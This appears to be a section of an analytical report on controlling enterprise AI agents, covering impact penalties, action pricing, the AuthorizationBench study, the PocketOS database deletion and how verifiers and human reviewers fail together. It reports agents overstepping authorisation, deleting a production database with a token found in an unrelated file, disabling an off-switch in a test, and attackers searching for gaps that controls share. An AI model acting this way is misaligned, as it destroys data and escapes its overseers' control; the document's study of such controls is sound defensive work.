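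The method still depended on a forecast. In one test, an agent could disable its off-switch before a shutdown due two steps later. Doing nothing for one step didn't yet cause the shutdown, so the formula measured little difference between disabling the switch and waiting. With the discount factor from the experiments, the penalty before scaling was 1, but it would have been 250 if the formula had compared disabling the switch with being shut down. The version that learned without a model of its world failed this test. The agent also never finished its task if the penalty's weight was above 1, and side effects returned if the weight was too low.

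Neither penalty would transfer easily to the accounts-payable agent. Paying $110 to a thief leaves the company with the same balance as paying it to a supplier, so the two payments restrict the company's options almost equally until the unpaid supplier complains. Either penalty would discourage a $48,400 payment much more than a $110 one, but a budget does that without a model of the world. Leaking prices would be even harder to discourage this way, since sending an email barely changes what the agent can do next. Krakovna and colleagues say their approach provides necessary ingredients, not a complete solution. Their tests and Turner's used worlds with a few squares and objects.

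*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) updates attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use, which removes much of the guesswork in setting it. The statistical method for this adjustment guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but not on how severe each one is, so an agent could empty a bank account and still stay within the limit.

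### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* borrows from insurance and prices each action before it runs. Software estimates how much more the company could lose by allowing the action than by using a fixed safe default, such as recording a proposed deletion instead of carrying it out, or drafting a large payment for a person to approve. It adds a margin for error and sets the total aside from a budget. If the budget can't cover it, the software uses the safe default or asks a person.

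The budget falls by the reserve, whether or not a loss follows. The guarantee has two assumptions. For each action *s*, the reserve must cover the loss with a high enough probability, given everything that has happened so far:

P(lossₛ ≤ reserveₛ) ≥ 1 − αₛ

The permitted chances of failure must also add up to no more than an overall limit, α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed total reserves, because the chance that at least one reserve falls short is at most the sum of the individual chances.

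Suppose the accounts-payable office wants 95% confidence that its reserves will cover the losses from each of a day's 20 payments. Splitting the remaining 5% equally allows each reserve a 0.25% chance of falling short. If 1 invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, 99.9% of payments cause no loss, so a reserve of zero would satisfy the condition. The software's own estimates should be more cautious than that, but the example shows that the guarantee limits how often losses exceed reserves but not by how much. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the probabilities also change, so a reserve based on ordinary invoices is far too small and the guarantee no longer applies.

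The paper's evidence comes from a database, a refund simulator and replayed records of simulated retail and airline agents. In a live test, three models worked on two database tasks in which a mistaken deletion would cause a loss. With a budget of 500 units, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. The damaging deletions required reserves of roughly 5,750 and 6,400, so the budget blocked them just as a ban would have.

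When the budget rose to 6,500, the software could let an agent delete an important table. Two of the models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The amount counted against the budget reflected how harmful the deletion might be, but it didn't prevent a mistaken deletion once the budget was large enough.

The refund simulator offers better evidence for pricing. A fixed cap on each action allowed about 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by importance, with an average loss of $287. Pricing with a budget of 700 units allowed 77% and roughly halved the average loss, to $147. However, the simulator had only five scenarios and used a loss model designed for the paper, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a real company.

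The stress tests are more informative about where the difficulty goes. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 with no reserve at all, because the software treated small payments as pre-approved. The remedy adds up payments to the same customer over a period:

reserve = 1.5 × (total − $50)

For a $500 total, this again gives a reserve of 675. The software has to calculate the reserve for the whole group before issuing any coupons, or the first few would go out before the budget ran short. The same problem arises when an agent wraps a command in another tool. An instruction to delete a table required a reserve of 1,000 when the software recognised it, but only 230 when it arrived through a general-purpose database tool. The stricter version reads the command inside the call before setting the reserve.

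Both repairs are rules about actions. One determines which payments belong together, and the other determines what kind of action a command really is. Pricing therefore depends on action rules more than it replaces them, but it adds a useful way to compare actions of the same kind by size.

*Insuring Every Action* also leaves privacy and most data theft outside its scope, so it has no price for the email containing 39 suppliers' details. To set one, the office would have to estimate what the recipient would do with its rivals' prices and how much the company would lose in later negotiations. A tool that writes notices from a fixed template prevents the leak without that estimate. Somebody still has to foresee the leak once to build the tool, but the software then doesn't have to forecast the consequences of every email.

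## Which control fits which misuse, and whether controls fail together

A company can usually build a control against a harm it foresees, but it has to decide which harms to prepare for first. Much of the research on agent security concerns attackers, who plant instructions or forge invoices, but agents also overreach with no attacker involved. The balance between the two affects which controls are useful, because some detect only signs of an attacker. It also affects how much protection a company gets from combining controls, since an attacker can search for an action that passes all of them.

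Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, considers attackers first in *Zero risk isn't the job*. His first question about any new agent is what untrusted content it reads. If the answer is "nothing", he puts the agent-specific risk "near zero". He also asks how much damage the agent could do if it were misaligned, but the "near zero" rating assumes that the agent's own behaviour matters little without an attacker.

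One of Clinton's own examples gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents by reading logs, running a Slack channel and drafting a report. Its inputs were all internal, so he rated its untrusted content as none. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived, then asked a second agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since made the arrangement routine. The outcome was good, but the agent had gone beyond its job in a way nobody had planned.

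OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a less welcome, though hypothetical, example. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but signing a contract has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that task.

### How AuthorizationBench judges authorisation

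*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user authorised. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, contains 286 tasks created by varying 44 documented cases of agents doing so. The tasks cover ten settings, including finance, travel and software development.

Each task has a three-part contract: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that exceed it. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose an error in some code and lets it consult a forum. The agent publishes the code in a forum reply from the user's account and then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task but exceeded its authorisation, because the user never allowed it to post. Zhang and colleagues count a run as out of authorisation if the agent performs any listed action, even if no harm follows.

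The test environment doesn't block the listed actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any listed action the agent proposes, but doesn't volunteer which actions are forbidden. Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The pressure may come from a vague instruction, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, it comes from malicious text that contains a command to take the forbidden action or forged permission for it.

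After each run, Claude Opus 5.5 read the full record, together with evidence of what had changed, and judged whether the agent had performed a listed action. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing those verdicts agreed with 97. In one disagreement, a user had asked an agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it also sent the venues, ticket tiers and a short memo. The person thought this exceeded the instruction, while the model classed the additions as context. The contracts can't remove that kind of ambiguity, and they miss any excess that isn't on the list.

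### One run in five

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools). The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

The share of runs in which an agent exceeded its authorisation ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Averages varied more across the four models (15.4% to 23.7%) than across the three harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%). The harness could still matter for a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

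More reasoning didn't reliably help. The overall rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Across the 12 combinations of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and no change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That goes too far. Every task contained a pressure to overstep and left the forbidden action available, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The benchmark is better evidence about which pressures work. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious, agents overstepped more often when it was not:

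| Pressure on the agent | All models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious text | 17.6% | 11.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% | 18.4% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 28.7% |

The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and it was in the same direction for every model. Developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

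But the table doesn't show that overreach causes more harm than attacks do. It compares agents that have already met one pressure or the other, and doesn't measure how often each occurs at work. The malicious texts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try another wording after a failure. And the benchmark counts an unwanted reaction to a pull request the same as an unauthorised payment, although an attacker would choose the payment.

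Agents didn't seem much more careful when the forbidden action would directly cause harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rate of overstepping was 17.9% with direct harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that checked only for harm would miss the 36.6% of all overstepping that occurred in tasks without direct harm.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and setting, but consultation may not have caused it, and the simulated user was always available, never got tired and knew exactly what was forbidden. How often agents consulted the user also depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%, so a company that wants a person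 to decide certain questions can't rely on the agent to raise them.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

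The agent needed a token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He hadn't realised that it also gave authority over the rest of Railway's interface, including deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so those were deleted too. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

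Nothing in Crane's account suggests an attacker. He published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation afterwards. The rest of the account comes from an angry customer, but Financial Express also quotes Railway's chief executive replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

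A token limited to domains would have stopped the agent. In that sense, the case is first a failure of the action-type bound, because the limit Crane thought he had set didn't exist. The instructions that the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them, but they didn't stop it. A rate limit wouldn't have stopped a single call. Railway could have asked a person to confirm the deletion, or kept the volume recoverable for a few days.

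### Excess that carries no trace of an attacker

Provenance checks suit planted instructions because the attacker's account number comes from a source the company doesn't trust. Overreach often involves no untrusted source. Suppose the manager tells the accounts-payable agent to clear the overdue invoices, and the agent also pays three that the company disputes. The account numbers match the supplier records, so the provenance check accepts all three payments. A filter that scans invoices for hostile instructions also misses the overreach, because the invoices contain no such instructions.

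A provenance check can catch an account number that the model invented, but it can't detect that a payment to a real supplier is being made too early.

Lists, budgets and purchase-order matches check a payment regardless of what led the agent to propose it, so a company can adopt them without knowing where most misuse comes from. But they don't define the agent's task. The three disputed invoices may be for goods that the company ordered and received, and then the payment system refuses them only if someone has recorded the dispute. OpenAI's subscription renewal would fail a purchase-order match, unless the office had exempted subscriptions because they rarely have purchase orders. To stop an agent from exceeding its task in these ways, the company needs a statement of the task from outside the model, such as a manager's declaration that excludes disputed invoices, or a person who knows about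 the dispute.

### Matching controls to misuse

The table uses the accounts-payable office's settings: the list of 40 suppliers, the $500 limit on each payment, the $2,500 daily budget and the purchase-order match. "Prevents" means the control blocks the misuse as long as the stated condition holds. "Caps" means it limits the loss without identifying the misuse. "May detect" means detection depends on a judgement or on incomplete records.

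| Misuse | Narrower parameters | Limits on amount and speed | Checks by the receiving system | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | Prevents, if the supplier list is correct | Caps, because the payment counts towards the daily budget | Prevents, if it takes the account number from correct records | May detect, if the screen shows that the account number is new |
| Excessive amount | Caps, at $500 a payment | Caps, at $2,500 a day | Prevents for ordered goods, because it pays only what is owed | May detect, if the screen shows the order and delivery |
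| Repetition | Does nothing, because each payment satisfies the rule | Caps, and sooner with a weekly limit for each supplier | Prevents for ordered goods, because its history shows the earlier payment | May detect, if the screen shows earlier payments |
| One irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts | Prevents, if the rule excludes that target | Does nothing, because any limit above zero allows one act | May detect, if its records show that the data is in use | May detect, because a person sees the request before it runs |
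| Leak in permitted text | Prevents, if a fixed template replaces free text | Does nothing, because the first email does most of the harm | May detect, if a model judge reads the text | May detect, if the screen shows where the text came from |
| Cumulative violation, such as copying raw invoice rows into a file and then sending it | Does nothing, if the rule sees only the current call | Caps only what it counts, such as records sent to one recipient | May detect, if it has a complete record of earlier steps | May detect, if the screen states the combined effect |

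Human confirmation has some effect in every row, which helps to explain its appeal, but it never prevents anything reliably.

The office has good reason to use different controls for its two permitted actions, mainly the match and the budget for "send payment" and a fixed template for "send email". The agent has no permission to delete anything, and continuing to withhold that permission is the simplest protection against an irreversible deletion.

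### When two checks multiply and when they don't

A company can also put several controls in front of the same action. People often estimate the result by multiplying the failure rates, but that is correct only if the controls fail independently. The general rule for a verifier followed by a human reviewer is

P(both fail) = P(verifier misses) × P(reviewer approves, given that the verifier missed)

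Suppose the verifier misses 10% of harmful payments, and a human reviewer who saw all the harmful payments would approve 24%. These illustrative figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for their monitor and for volunteers using their ledger. If the errors are independent, the reviewer also approves 24% of the verifier's misses, so 2.4% of harmful payments get through. If people tend to miss the same harmful payments as the verifier, the reviewer might approve 80% of the verifier's misses, and 8% of harmful payments would get through.

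Separate tests of the two controls can't distinguish these situations. Out of 1,000 harmful payments:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier misses | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer would approve, if shown all 1,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Reviewer approves among the verifier's 100 misses | 24 | 80 |
| Harmful payments that pass both | 2.4% | 8% |

In the second column, the reviewer would approve 80 of the 100 payments that the verifier misses and 160 of the 900 that it catches, again 240 in total. Each control scores the same as before, but the reviewer now stops only a fifth of the payments that the verifier misses, instead of about three-quarters. In the best case, she would catch all 100 payments that the verifier misses. In the worst case, she would approve all 100, and her review would add nothing.

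The difference grows with repeated attempts. If an attacker submits 30 false invoices that pass or fail independently, and nobody reacts to the refusals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 52% at a pass rate of 2.4% and about 92% at a pass rate of 8%.

### Why errors coincide

Controls can fail together because they rely on the same record. Suppose a clerk believes a forged letter and changes a supplier's account number in the company's records. The supplier list, the provenance check, the payment system's own lookup and the manager's approval screen all read that field. If each of the four missed 10% of wrong recipients for unrelated reasons, only 1 in 10,000 would pass them all. But if the clerk also accepts 2% of forged letters, and every check then relies on the false record, the combined failure rate is

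0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 2.01%

That is about 200 times higher. Further checks against the same record can't bring it below 2%, but calling the supplier on a previously known number can.

Shared text has a similar effect when the agent, a model judge and the manager all read the same persuasive invoice. In an SC Media commentary, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks recommends using different models so that no single weakness affects all of them. This makes sense, but it helps only as far as the models make different mistakes, and Maor gives no measurements. Different models also won't help if they all receive the same false delivery note.

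An attacker makes controls more likely to fail together by searching for gaps they share, and can avoid some checks by staying under the manager's approval threshold. An agent that overreaches isn't searching for gaps, so it is more reasonable to assume that controls fail independently in that case. That assumption can still be wrong when the instruction is ambiguous. In the AuthorizationBench disagreement over performance dates, a model judge accepted the same broad reading of the request that the agent had acted on. Such a judge would add little protection against an agent that misreads requests in the same way.

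The manager may also read less carefully because she knows that software has already checked the payment. In that case, the verifier raises the reviewer's error rate, and tests of the reviewer alone will underestimate that rate.

### The evidence on joint failure

No published study appears to be designed to measure how often a verifier and a human reviewer miss the same harmful actions by an agent. Researchers have tested many of the individual controls, and some have removed parts of a control to see what each part contributes, but those tests don't supply the conditional probability that the calculation needs. Hossain and colleagues tested both a gate and human reviewers, but on different cases.

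Anthropic's test of permission prompts in Claude Code comes closest to showing whether controls fail together. If the automated check ran on one dangerous command for each of the 1,053 testers and blocked 89%, it allowed about 116. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their errors were independent of the check's, they should have refused about 16 of those 116. They refused six, or roughly 5%.

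| | Dangerous commands that pass |
|---|---|
| Automated check alone | 11% |
| Both, if errors were independent | 9.5% |
| Both, from the reported counts | About 10.4% |

The testers therefore seem to have done worse on the commands that the software missed, perhaps because those commands looked least dangerous. This estimate is based on six refusals and rounded percentages, and Anthropic didn't design the test to answer this question. The shared errors also made little practical difference, because the testers caught so little anyway. They would matter more with a more careful reviewer.

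A company could measure the dependence directly by sending the same planted payments through both controls and recording which ones each would stop. It would need many payments, because if the verifier misses 10%, 500 planted payments produce only about 50 misses on which to judge the reviewer. Planting one payment a week would take almost ten years to reach 500, so the company would have to run a separate test with prepared cases. The reviewer also shouldn't know which cases are part of the test, or she will probably read more carefully than usual.

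Few companies seem ready to test whether controls fail together. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. The developers used human oversight, access control, validation and limits on actions. One of them remarked that an agent can break its rules, so "the constraints are not really constraints". The developers also lacked reliable ways to assess whether these measures worked, and without a good test of one control, a company cannot test how two fail together.

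### Developers' advice and companies' practice

OpenAI recommends layers of control and says no single control can determine that an action is safe. Its guide treats instructions to the model as a weak defence. It tells companies to enforce limits close to the effect, so that the payment system applies the payment threshold, and not to rely on an advisory check alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. It also asks companies to identify the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it meets another independent decision. For the accounts-payable agent limited only by action type, that outcome is the loss of the whole $48,400.

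The guide calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds or contacts customers. If a person had to do every check, the accounts-payable office would be back to 40 approvals a day. But OpenAI also wants well-chosen thresholds that let routine work continue, so a purchase-order match could serve as the independent check for most invoices. OpenAI advises companies to test capabilities in combination as well as separately, but the guide gives no figures for how often its layers of control fail together.

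Clinton similarly would remove dangerous operations from the agent's tools, so that an agent with no delete operation can't attempt a deletion through those tools. An agent that reads email and uses web search results should, by default, only draft emails for a person to send. He calls a list of permitted network destinations the "strongest control against prompt injection", because it keeps the agent from sending stolen data to a destination an attacker controls. The list works against a leak to a stranger's server, but not against a permitted email to a listed supplier.

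Both companies sell agents and have an interest in telling customers that the risk is manageable. Their agreement is still informative. Both want limits enforced outside the model and don't trust instructions to enforce them.

Many companies seem to put other controls ahead of defining what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Guardrails built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight were among the most common. Yet most respondents agreed that limiting an AI's access matters more than predicting every threat.

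Illumio benefits if companies conclude that they need stricter limits, so some caution is sensible. The question also let companies pick only two answers, and one that picked human oversight and containment might still define permissions carefully. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, argues that companies put off restrictions because it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and they don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. This is a plausible explanation for the low ranking.

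Other surveys point the same way:

- When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey said the action requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said the company blocks it automatically.
- ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, found that 36% of respondents to its 2026 poll have people approve most AI actions before execution.
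- Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempts an action. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), that survey had 202 respondents and was commissioned by Cequence, which sells such checks.

The surveys also suggest that agents often exceed their limits. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. In Illumio's survey, about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent start an action that nobody had approved. Neither figure separates attacks from overreach, so they don't show which is more common.

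Many companies would struggle to tell from their own records whether an unwanted payment came from a planted instruction or the agent's own choice. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The rest would also have trouble running a monitor for cumulative violations, which depends on a complete log.
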